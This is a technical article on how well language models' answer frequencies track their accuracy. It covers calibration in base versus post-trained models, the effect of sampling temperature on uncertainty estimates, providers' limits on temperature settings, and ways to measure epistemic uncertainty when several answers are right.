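| Base | Word or sentence | Well calibrated in nearly all cases |
| Base | Step by step | Underconfident on both mathematics sets |
| Post-trained | Word or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained | Step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

For base models answering directly, calibration error had no correlation with accuracy. A model with under a billion parameters gets far more questions wrong than one with 70 billion, but how often it gives an answer still roughly matches how often that answer is right. Earlier researchers found that calibration improves with size when measured by the probabilities of multiple-choice options, so this result may be specific to how Nakkiran and colleagues define confidence.

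Confidence estimated from 50 samples is slightly too high when the model is guessing. If a model spread its answers evenly over 365 possible birthdays, the most common of 50 answers would usually appear twice, so the measured confidence would be 4% instead of 0.3%. This error is too small to affect the overall pattern.

The theory also helps explain why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models aren't. Developers of classifiers care mainly about the number of mistakes, and often continue training after the loss on new images starts to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

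### What post-training changes

The theorem gives no reason to expect calibration in a model trained to maximise something other than the probability of text, although it doesn't rule it out. For example, suppose a model is trained with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. On some questions, it gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and these are their true chances of being right. If it samples in these proportions, it gets the reward on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%, of such questions. If it always gives the first answer, it gets the reward on 60% of them. Training therefore pushes it towards putting 100% probability on an answer that is right 60% of the time.

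Nakkiran and colleagues tried to identify which stage of post-training harms calibration by comparing three related models with 7 billion parameters. The original Mistral base model was well calibrated. A version trained further on example conversations, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining, was also more or less well calibrated. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), was much worse calibrated. DPO trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The comparison suggests that preference training harms calibration, but it covers only one line of models. In the original abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, and in the later conference version they refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures".

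Another possible cause is the chat format, since people rarely use post-trained models without it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the format from that of post-training by running six post-trained models with and without the format on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the format and 0.22 with it, so most of the increase came from the changed weights. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the options A to D, which for one-token answers are the frequencies that sampling at $T = 1$ would approach. But these models had gone through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison can't show which one was responsible.

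Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, took a post-trained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and trained it further in different ways on the same data from seven tasks. Supervised training on correct answers, including the model's own correct solutions, reduced the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, and so did GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that favours responses scoring above the average for the same question. They measured confidence from token probabilities, partly by asking the model whether its answer was correct, so their result isn't directly about answer frequencies. But it supports the idea that the loss function matters more than whether the model is trained further.

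*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found the same trade-off. Models trained with GRPO were 3% more accurate on average than models given supervised training, but they were extremely overconfident.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to break calibration. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) attributes poor calibration under GRPO to updates that depend only on the reward, and reports both high accuracy and good calibration on mathematics when the updates also account for the model's uncertainty. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) likewise blame rewards that depend only on correctness, which penalize confident and hesitant wrong answers equally. Developers can also recalibrate a model without changing its weights by fitting a new temperature on held-out data, as Lamb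 and colleagues do.

### Why step-by-step reasoning breaks the match

Base models that reason step by step on mathematics are underconfident, whereas most post-trained models are overconfident. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to every problem reach the right answer, and the rest contain slips that lead to many different wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common one nearly every time, although the model's semantic confidence is only 60%. That figure is accurate only as the chance that a single randomly drawn solution is correct.

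In this example, the formula for $\Delta(\tau)$ gives a possible saving of up to 0.51 nats per problem, more than twenty times as much as in the 70% and 60% example. Training doesn't achieve this saving because, to favour solutions that end in the most common answer, the model would have to predict while writing the first line which openings are more likely to lead to a slip. Usually it can't identify them until it has done the working. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that reasoning is useful for the same reason, since it lets a model reach answers that it could not have produced at once.

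The same base models were calibrated on the same mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately. They got many more problems wrong, but their confidence was correspondingly low.

#### Newer reasoning models

Results are mixed for models trained to reason at length. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long responses from 12 post-trained models, including reasoning models such as gpt-oss and versions of DeepSeek-R1. With ten samples per prompt, the share of matching answers tracked accuracy well, even on difficult science questions. Answer-token probabilities were much less useful, because many of the models put nearly all their probability on one option whether or not it was right.

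This seems to contradict the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in post-trained models, but the two studies measured different things. For multiple-choice problems, Müller and colleagues showed the model one option at a time and had it reason about whether that option was correct, so the answer frequencies are for yes-or-no judgements. One of their main summary measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even if a model were always right half as often as its confidence implied. Their calibration plots show that confidence matched accuracy more closely than that. They left base models out of this part of the study, so it can't show how much calibration the models lost in post-training.

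A study by Ding, cited in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), found a much less favourable result on the same hard science benchmark, GPQA. GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed. Shuffling the order of the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions. Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately, which avoids much of this problem and may explain part of the difference between their result and Ding's. Althoubi warns that Ding's data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions.

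In his own experiment, Althoubi isolated the effect of reasoning by using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. In all ten comparisons, turning it on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the proportion of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

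A wrong answer can win a vote if enough samples repeat it, so a model of this kind could be overconfident on the problems it still gets wrong, unlike a base model whose wrong answers vary across samples. But the experiment doesn't measure calibration at $T = 1$, because Althoubi sampled at $T = 0.6$ with a top-p cut-off of 0.95, which makes answers more alike in both modes.

### What calibration does not guarantee

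Calibration is an average over a set of questions. In the invented DEEPSEEK example, the model answers "2" with probability 0.57. If the model were perfectly calibrated, 57% of the top answers it gave with that probability would be right, but "2" would still be wrong, and the answer frequencies would not distinguish it from the right ones.

Voting can lower accuracy when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30%, a single sample has a 30% chance of being right, but the most common answer among many samples will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting over 64 samples lowered small models' expected accuracy on most of the problems in a hard science benchmark. This can happen even if a model is perfectly calibrated, as long as top answers with 40% of the vote are right 40% of the time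 overall.

The average can also hide differences between kinds of question. A model with 70% confidence throughout could be right on 90% of geography questions and 50% of medical ones. In theory, training should limit such mismatches, because a model that can recognise medical questions could lower its loss by reducing its confidence on those alone. Nakkiran and colleagues use a similar argument to explain how one model can be calibrated on both trivia and mathematics. The argument doesn't apply to a group of questions that the model can't tell apart from the rest.

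The result also covers only the most likely answer. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect every answer's probability to match its accuracy, because that would require more reweightings than a model can learn. Semantic entropy depends on the probabilities of all the answers, so it could be misleading even if a base model satisfies their condition and its top answer is well calibrated.

The loss measures how closely a model matches its training text, which can be false. If 80% of the passages that answer a question repeat a misconception, a model that has learned them perfectly will repeat it in 80% of its answers, correctly predicting what people write. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that people often answer with misconceptions.

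## Which temperature gives the best uncertainty estimate

Any method that compares repeated answers has to sample them at some temperature. The temperature carries no information about the model's uncertainty, but it affects how well the answers reveal that uncertainty. If the temperature is too low, the model gives the same answer every time even when it is uncertain, and if it is too high, the answers vary even when the model has little uncertainty.

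A model might answer one question correctly with probability 0.95 at $T = 1$ and spread the other 0.05 evenly over 50 wrong answers. On a second question it guesses, giving one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Every answer is a single token. The software samples five answers to each question and treats the model as certain only if all five agree. For each of four temperatures, the table gives the chance of agreement on each question and the AUROC for telling the known question from the guessed one.

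| Temperature | Known question: all agree | Guessed question: all agree | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

At $T = 2$, the 50 wrong answers together have 62% of the probability on the known question, so samples agree less often on it than on the guessed one, and the score is worse than chance. Of these four temperatures, 0.5 works best, but that depends on the probabilities in the example. If the two guesses were equally likely, lowering the temperature would not make the samples converge on one of them, and 0.1 would work better than 0.5.

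*Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper on measuring uncertainty from the text of answers alone, ran most of its tests at $T = 1$ and repeated them at 0.5. It reports that uncertainty was harder to estimate at the lower temperature, and that such methods should not work at all at very low temperatures. Later measurements show that temperature matters more than Farquhar and colleagues suggested in 2024, when they remarked that semantic entropy was not particularly sensitive to the sampling scheme.

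### One temperature or several

*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) tested five uncertainty methods on four older models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. The questions, up to 1,000 per dataset, covered trivia, real Google searches, biology and simple arithmetic. The best fixed temperature for semantic entropy depended on both the model and the dataset. For Falcon-40B, it was 0.6 on TriviaQA but 0.3 on SVAMP, the arithmetic set. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on TriviaQA.

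Finding the best temperature for each model and dataset takes graded answers and a lot of sampling. Cecere and colleagues propose a method called Monte Carlo Temperature, which avoids this search by giving each repeated answer its own temperature. In their experiments, they drew five temperatures without replacement from a list of five (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0). Every question therefore got the same five values, so despite the method's name, chance played no part in which values were used.

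In the invented example above, this mixture works roughly as a hedge should. Its AUROC is 0.87, below the 0.92 at $T = 0.5$ but far above the 0.54 at $T = 0.1$.

The researchers compared the mixture with three fixed temperatures. The first was the best possible one, chosen with knowledge of the test results. The second was a compromise, the temperature that did best on average for other models and datasets. The third was picked at random. On average over all methods, models and datasets, the mixture fell 3.77% short of the best possible AUROC, the compromise 5.34% and the random choice 5.85%. The mixture beat the compromise in 63% of the comparisons.

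The overall averages hide large differences between methods. The next table shows the study's AUROC figures averaged over the 12 model-dataset pairs for which token probabilities were available.

| Method | Best fixed temperature | Mixture | Compromise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.764 | 0.740 | 0.724 | 0.711 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
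| Naive entropy (over texts) | 0.698 | 0.676 | 0.668 | 0.666 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.637 | 0.640 | 0.656 |

Semantic entropy at a random temperature did better than naive entropy at its best temperature. This partly supports the 2024 remark, since grouping answers by meaning mattered more than the temperature. But a random temperature lowered semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.053 on average, which is most of its lead over naive entropy, and some individual drops were larger. For Falcon-40B on SVAMP, the compromise temperature lowered it from 0.768 to 0.654, while the mixture reached 0.781 on the same questions. The mixture can beat the "best possible" setting because that setting uses only one temperature at a time.

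P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, did worse with a mixture of five temperatures than with one chosen at random. It scores an answer by the probability of the word "true" rather than by how much the samples vary, so there was less reason to expect mixing temperatures to help.

Cecere and colleagues also report that the mixture is statistically on par with the best fixed temperature. This claim is weak because, with 1,000 questions, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.03. The mixture's average shortfall is about the same size, so a real shortfall could easily go undetected. Some of the shortfall may not be real, though, because picking the highest of several noisy scores on the test questions favours temperatures that scored well by chance.

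*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025), which studies translating problems into formal logic, also argues for drawing one sample at each of many temperatures, because this covers the range, while repeated draws at a few fixed temperatures produce many near-duplicates and leave gaps between the settings. It also describes schedules that concentrate samples at either middle or low temperatures.

Mixing temperatures makes the answer frequencies harder to interpret. Five answers drawn at five temperatures don't estimate the model's distribution at any of them, unlike ten answers drawn at $T = 1$, which estimate its distribution at that temperature. This does no harm if the score is only used for ranking, which is what Cecere and colleagues measured. Reading 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right requires evidence that agreement rates match accuracy.

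### Tests on reasoning

Temperature has also had little consistent effect in some tests. Zhao measured the entropy of final answers after each step of a solution, sampling completions at a temperature of 0.7, reasoning that lower temperatures would hide uncertainty and higher ones would add noise. Zhao then varied the temperature. The table shows how much more often the model was right when the entropy never rose than when it did.

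| Temperature of the completions | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 16.6 |
| 0.7 | 21.9 |
| 1.0 | 14.4 |

The gap stayed large at every temperature, so the effect doesn't depend on the choice of 0.7. But the table doesn't show which temperature is best, because the gap varied as much between Zhao's reruns at 0.7 as it did between temperatures.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer optimum, between 0.7 and 1.0, for a model that reasons about a post before labelling it. As in other reasoning tasks, the model's probability for a label tends to end up close to 0 or 1. Sampling several chains of reasoning and combining their probabilities moved some of these extreme values towards the middle. At temperatures up to 1.0, extra samples always helped, but by less and less.

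### Fitting a temperature to graded answers

Temperature scaling is a more principled way to choose the temperature, and it aims at calibration. It divides all of a model's logits by one number, chosen to maximize the total log probability of the correct answers on examples the model did not see in training. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), an early study of calibration in question answering, credits the method to Guo and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to correct overconfident image classifiers.

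If a classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs is 90% confident, the gap between its two logits is $\ln 9$, or 2.20. If it is right on only 70% of such pictures, the gap should be $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.85, so the fitted temperature is 2.20 divided by 0.85, about 2.6. If it is right on 97% of them, the fitted temperature is about 0.63. A fitted temperature above 1 therefore indicates overconfidence, and one below 1 indicates underconfidence.

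The fitted temperature summarises how far the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy on a set of questions, so unlike an arbitrary setting, it is linked to what the model knows. But this information comes from the graded answers and describes the whole set, not any single question.

Temperature scaling can't improve discrimination in a two-class image classifier, because it divides the gap between the two logits by the same number for every image, which leaves the images in the same order of confidence. With sampled text, however, changing the temperature changes which answers appear and how they fall into groups, so it can change how the questions rank by uncertainty.

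Lamb and colleagues tested how well this works for the meanings of answers. They used three post-trained models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and three datasets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real Google searches) test recall, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. For each model and dataset, they fitted a temperature on about 60,000 questions and used 2,000 others to choose between versions of the fit. They then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 test questions and grouped the answers by meaning.

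The table gives the results for Qwen, with confidence measured by each group's share of the ten answers. The AUROC is for the entropy of those shares. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across equal-size bins of questions sorted by confidence. The labels for the two fixed temperatures are the paper's.

| Dataset | Measure | Labelled $T = 1.0$ | Labelled $T = 0.5$ | Fitted |
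|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| | Calibration error | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Natural Questions | AUROC | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| | Calibration error | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| SQuAD | AUROC | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |
| | Calibration error | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |

The fitted temperature gave the best AUROC on all three datasets and greatly reduced the calibration error on the two that test memory. The improvement didn't depend much on the number of samples. In a test with Llama on Natural Questions, AUROC was about as good with 5 samples as with 25, while calibration improved up to about 10 samples.

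#### All the fitted temperatures are 1 or higher

An appendix lists the temperatures behind the fitted results. For the measure in the table, they are as follows.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.26 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Qwen | 1.80 | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| Ministral | 1.18 | 1.70 | 1.09 |

The fitted temperatures for all seven confidence measures in the study range from 1.00 to 2.41. This agrees with the reports that post-trained models are overconfident, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated at $T = 1$. The fitted temperature was highest on Natural Questions, where the models were also least accurate. Qwen's accuracy there was 33%, compared with 53% on TriviaQA.

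But these temperatures are hard to reconcile with the columns for the fixed settings. If Qwen is overconfident at $T = 1$ and needs a temperature of 1.80, lowering the temperature to 0.5 should make its answers agree more and its overconfidence worse. Yet according to the column labels, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 nearly halves the calibration error on TriviaQA, and raising it to 1.80 halves the error again.

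The most likely explanation is that the paper swapped the labels of the two fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1.0. For Ministral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was exactly 1.00 for five of the seven measures, so the fitted results should match those labelled 1.0. For four of the five, the calibration error is instead within 0.001 of the result labelled 0.5. Results from another method in the study, which adjusts the logit of each token separately, also suggest a swap. The method's AUROC for Qwen is 0.839 on TriviaQA and 0.665 on SQuAD, almost the same as in the column labelled 0.5. This would make sense if that column showed the unmodified model at $T = 1$ and the adjustments were slight.

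With the labels exchanged, Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA rises steadily with temperature, from 0.766 at 0.5 to 0.834 at 1.0 and 0.853 at 1.80, and its calibration error falls. The main finding holds with either labelling, since the fitted temperature beats both fixed ones. But a reader who trusts the printed labels would conclude that 0.5 is a better default than 1.0 for these models, when the reverse is probably true. The benefit of fitting over using $T = 1$ would also be smaller than the comparison with the column labelled 1.0 suggests.

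#### Ranking and calibration can need different temperatures

The SQuAD results show that a low calibration error can be misleading. Qwen answered 94.4% of these questions correctly. A model with the same accuracy that gave the same answer all ten times would have a confidence of 100% on every question, so its calibration error would equal its error rate, 0.056. Qwen's calibration errors at the two fixed temperatures, 0.050 and 0.051, are hardly better, and at one of them its AUROC was close to chance. Raising the temperature to 1.75 increased the AUROC to 0.780 and the calibration error only slightly, which is well worth accepting when the goal is to decide which answers to check.

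The opposite can happen with a base model. Unlike the three models that Lamb and colleagues used, Falcon-40B was not trained to follow instructions. If its answer frequencies matched its accuracy at $T = 1$, as base models' often do, the temperatures that ranked its answers best, 0.6 and 0.3, would have made it overconfident. Falcon-7B-Instruct, which is post-trained, did best on TriviaQA at 1.0, the highest temperature that Cecere and colleagues tested, and might have done better still at a higher one. Two Falcon models are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the idea that post-training sharpens the distribution and a higher temperature partly undoes that sharpening.

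High temperatures can also do more harm to long answers than to short ones, because one badly chosen token can spoil everything after it. Lamb and colleagues wouldn't have seen this, because they used four to ten worked examples to get the models to reply in a few words. Kong and Lin found that an 8-billion-parameter model's responses were already much worse at $T = 1.5$. At a temperature of 2.41, a long chain of reasoning would probably be nonsense.

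The answer shown to the user doesn't have to come from the high-temperature samples, and in the 2024 study it didn't. Lamb and colleagues compared greedy answers with answers from the largest group of samples, and found that entropy usually predicted correctness better for the second kind. For Qwen on SQuAD at the fitted temperatures, the AUROC was 0.707 for greedy answers and 0.780 for answers from the largest group. The grading may have contributed to this difference, because an answer from the largest group counted as correct if any of up to four responses from that group was correct.

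### What users can still set

All these methods require choosing the temperature, which is no longer possible with many of the most capable commercial models. In October 2025, Anthropic still let developers set either the temperature or the top-p cut-off for its Claude 4.5 models, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic removed the temperature, top-p and top-k settings with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5.

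The restriction also applies to Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three settings and warns that some values produce an error. LiteLLM, a library for connecting to different models, specifies that any temperature or top-p other than the default is rejected for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

Microsoft's list of unsupported settings showed similar limits for OpenAI's reasoning models. An example in TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions* still sets a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can set any temperature and read every logit.

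An interface that returns an error for a forbidden temperature setting at least alerts the developer, but OpenRouter ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and answers as usual. A researcher who used it to compare temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 would get three sets of answers from the same default and might conclude that temperature makes no difference. Monte Carlo Temperature would likewise become ordinary repeated sampling without anyone noticing.

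Developers who use the newer Claude models can instead adjust "effort", which controls how deeply the model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can't switch off that model's reasoning. Effort is a poor substitute for temperature because it changes how much the model reasons, not just how randomly it chooses words. More reasoning can make answers more accurate, but Althoubi found that it can also make wrong answers more alike. If answers vary less at high effort, the model may have found the right answer or may be repeating the same mistake.

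### Methods that survive the restrictions

Methods that need only the text of repeated answers still work, as long as the provider's default settings leave some randomness. They include vote shares, counts of distinct meanings, similarity scores, SelfCheckGPT and the discrete version of semantic entropy. The lack of token probabilities makes little difference, since discrete semantic entropy did nearly as well as the full version in tests by Cecere and colleagues. They had to use text-only methods for Llama 3.1 because their interface to it returned only text.

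Token entropy, perplexity and naive entropy need the model's probabilities, so they are unavailable when the interface hides those probabilities. Software can still estimate P(True) more crudely by asking the model many times whether an answer is true and counting the replies.

Users of a restricted model must accept the temperature the company has chosen. For a post-trained model, a default of 1 would be reasonable for measuring uncertainty, though the fitted temperatures suggest that a higher temperature would often be better for short answers. A company could also change its default between versions. The same amount of agreement between sampled answers would then indicate a different level of uncertainty, and a threshold a developer tuned on the old version could fail on the new one.

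Repeated sampling can be expensive when every answer includes reasoning. At Fable 5.2's listed price of $40 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token response costs 8 cents and ten cost 80 cents, excluding the prompt.

Another source of variation is the prompt. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) describes repeated sampling in which the prompt can stay fixed or change between samples. A user could ask for Adam Kalai's birthday in ten wordings. If the model gives a different date each time, its epistemic uncertainty about the date is probably high. But the variation across wordings reflects sensitivity to phrasing as well as the spread of answers to one prompt. To separate the two, the user would have to ask each question several times in each wording, which again multiplies the number of samples needed.

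Users can also apply a form of temperature scaling after sampling, by raising each answer's vote share to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1, with $\tau$ fitted on graded questions. At $\tau = 2$, a vote of eight to two becomes 67% to 33% instead of 80% to 20%. A unanimous vote stays at 100% for every $\tau$, because answers that were never sampled keep a share of zero. Sampling at a higher temperature might have produced some of those answers, but users of the restricted models can no longer do this.

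## Questions with many good answers, and creative writing

Repeated sampling can make a model seem uncertain about facts it has learned. Suppose a model has learned that an obscure person was born in a French city, but not which one. A user asks it to name a French city and, in a separate prompt, asks where that person was born. In this invented example, the model answers both prompts with Paris 40% of the time, Lyon 30%, Marseille 20% and Toulouse 10%. All four answers to the first prompt are correct, but at most one is correct for the second, where the model is guessing.

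The entropy of the answers is 1.28 nats in both cases. Any other score that depends only on these four probabilities is also the same in both, including the winning answer's share of the vote, the average agreement between samples, and any combination of such scores. Taking more samples doesn't help distinguish the cases. If each city is a single token, changing the temperature doesn't help either, since it alters both distributions in the same way.

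Anyone who reads the two prompts can see that one has many right answers. The limit applies to scores that ignore the question. A method that separates the two cases must use other information, such as the wording of the prompt, the network's internal states, or how the answers change when someone alters the prompt or the network.

The same question can also produce either several correct answers or several invented ones. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) gives the example of asking for a way to measure the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe expands. A model might name the distance ladder in one answer and time delays in gravitational lensing in another, and both would be right. It might instead invent one method that uses "intergalactic neutrino winds" and another that uses moonlight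 on asteroids. Each pair contains two different meanings, so semantic entropy is the same for both.

### Measuring ignorance when several answers are right

To measure ignorance on such questions, researchers first have to decide how a perfectly informed model would answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, assume that it would give each answer with some true probability $p^*_i$. If the actual model gives probability $p_i$, its average penalty splits into two parts:

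$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i = H(p^*) + \sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}.$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric part, which even a perfect model would have. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, and it measures epistemic uncertainty. If the true distribution for the city prompt matches the model's 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the divergence is zero. For the birthplace prompt, the true distribution puts all the probability on one city. If that city is Toulouse, the divergence is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30 nats.

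Tomov and colleagues prove that this can happen with any answer distribution. The model's distribution doesn't rule out either of two extremes. The true distribution might match it exactly, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero, or might put all its probability on the answer that the model considers least likely, which makes the epistemic uncertainty at least $\ln K$ for $K$ possible answers.

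The same framework explains why entropy works well on ordinary trivia. When a question has one right answer, the epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the right one. Low entropy means that the model gives one answer a high probability. That answer could still be wrong, but a model with a low average loss can't often be confidently wrong. When a question has several right answers, high entropy no longer implies high epistemic uncertainty, and low entropy is weaker evidence that the uncertainty is low.

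Disagreement between networks has the same problem. Suppose one network always names Elsa as a princess in the film *Frozen* and another always names Anna. Their mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two networks. But if a perfectly informed model would name each princess half the time, the average of the two networks is exactly right. One could object that each network is still wrong about the distribution, and that the proof doesn't count this as an error only because it uses their average.

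### Tests on questions with known answer distributions

To find out how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues estimated true distributions from English Wikipedia. For each question, they counted the passages that linked its key words to each accepted answer and used an entailment model to check that the passages stated the fact. For the *Frozen* question, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

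They then tested seven ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty on base and post-trained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the range of scores for five of these methods. A score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher true epistemic uncertainty, so random guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe is a simple model that predicts the uncertainty from the language model's hidden states, and the ensemble combines the three model families.

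| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Dependence between successive answers | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Ensemble disagreement was among the best methods on TriviaQA but useless on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues conclude that hidden states add no information beyond the output distribution. That seems slightly too strong, because the linear probe beat semantic entropy for all six models on MAQA\*. But the probe was trained on examples with known uncertainty, which gave it an advantage, and its scores were still low.

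The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also somewhat doubtful. Suppose a model answers the city prompt with Paris 97% of the time and each of the other three cities 1% of the time. All its answers are correct, yet its divergence from the 40, 30, 20 and 10% distribution is about 1.5 nats. By this measure, a habit of giving the most obvious answer counts as ignorance, and post-training often encourages this habit. Tomov and colleagues found similar frequencies in two other text collections, and their results for output-based scores held up when they perturbed the estimated distributions. But they know of no evidence that a model with unlimited data would match those frequencies.

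### Predicting wrong answers on ambiguous questions

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested how well six uncertainty scores predict wrong answers, counting an answer as correct if it matched any of a question's reference answers. For example, both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are acceptable answers to "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" High semantic entropy was associated with many more errors on unambiguous questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was similar whether the entropy was high or low.

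They then tried giving the error predictor information about which questions were ambiguous. They trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another on unambiguous ones, and combined the two using either the dataset's ambiguity label or a separate ambiguity classifier. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. The measure is 0 if rejecting answers by score is no better than rejecting them at random, and 1 if it rejects every wrong answer before any right one.

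| Score | Dataset | Alone | With labels | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Successive answers | AmbigQA | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six scores | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Oddly, predicted ambiguity often helped more than the labels it was meant to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label. Another explanation is that the classifier takes uncertainty scores as inputs, so its output may contain information about errors as well as ambiguity. This would account for the jump from 0.204 to 0.568 on TriviaQA, where the labels gave no improvement. The gain from the labels, about 0.03 to 0.05 for semantic entropy, is probably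 a better estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity helps. With all six scores together, the gain was at most 0.02.

Recognising ambiguity is also hard. The classifier's AUROC was about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, where a language model produced the labels.

### Offering the model an answer

A person who doesn't know a fact will often accept a suggested answer, while someone who knows that many answers are possible has no reason to prefer the suggested one. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested whether language models behave similarly. In their examples, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural next word, while "Vänern is" has many.

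The test works on single tokens and needs no training. It takes the model's most probable next tokens, such as the top three, and builds a new prompt for each from the original text, the candidate token, a document separator, and the original text again. The model then predicts the next token for each prompt. If it now strongly favours the candidate, the entropy of its prediction falls. The score is the lowest entropy across the candidates, and a low score suggests that the original uncertainty was epistemic.

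Ahdritz and colleagues first showed that a network can learn this behaviour. They trained a small model, with about 100 million parameters, on artificial questions whose answers were 0 or 1. Some questions kept a single randomly chosen answer, while others got a new random answer every time. The first bit of each question showed which kind it was. When the prompt included an answer, the trained model copied it if the question was the fixed kind, even if the answer was wrong, and ignored it if the question was the random kind.

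Real text has no such bit, and no list of which tokens have only one good continuation. The researchers therefore used a larger model as a proxy for the truth. If LLaMA 7B was uncertain about a token and LLaMA 65B was almost certain, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both were about equally uncertain, they counted it as aleatoric. They excluded the cases in between. On recent Wikipedia articles, the copying test had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 for pairs of LLaMA models, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the smaller model's entropy.

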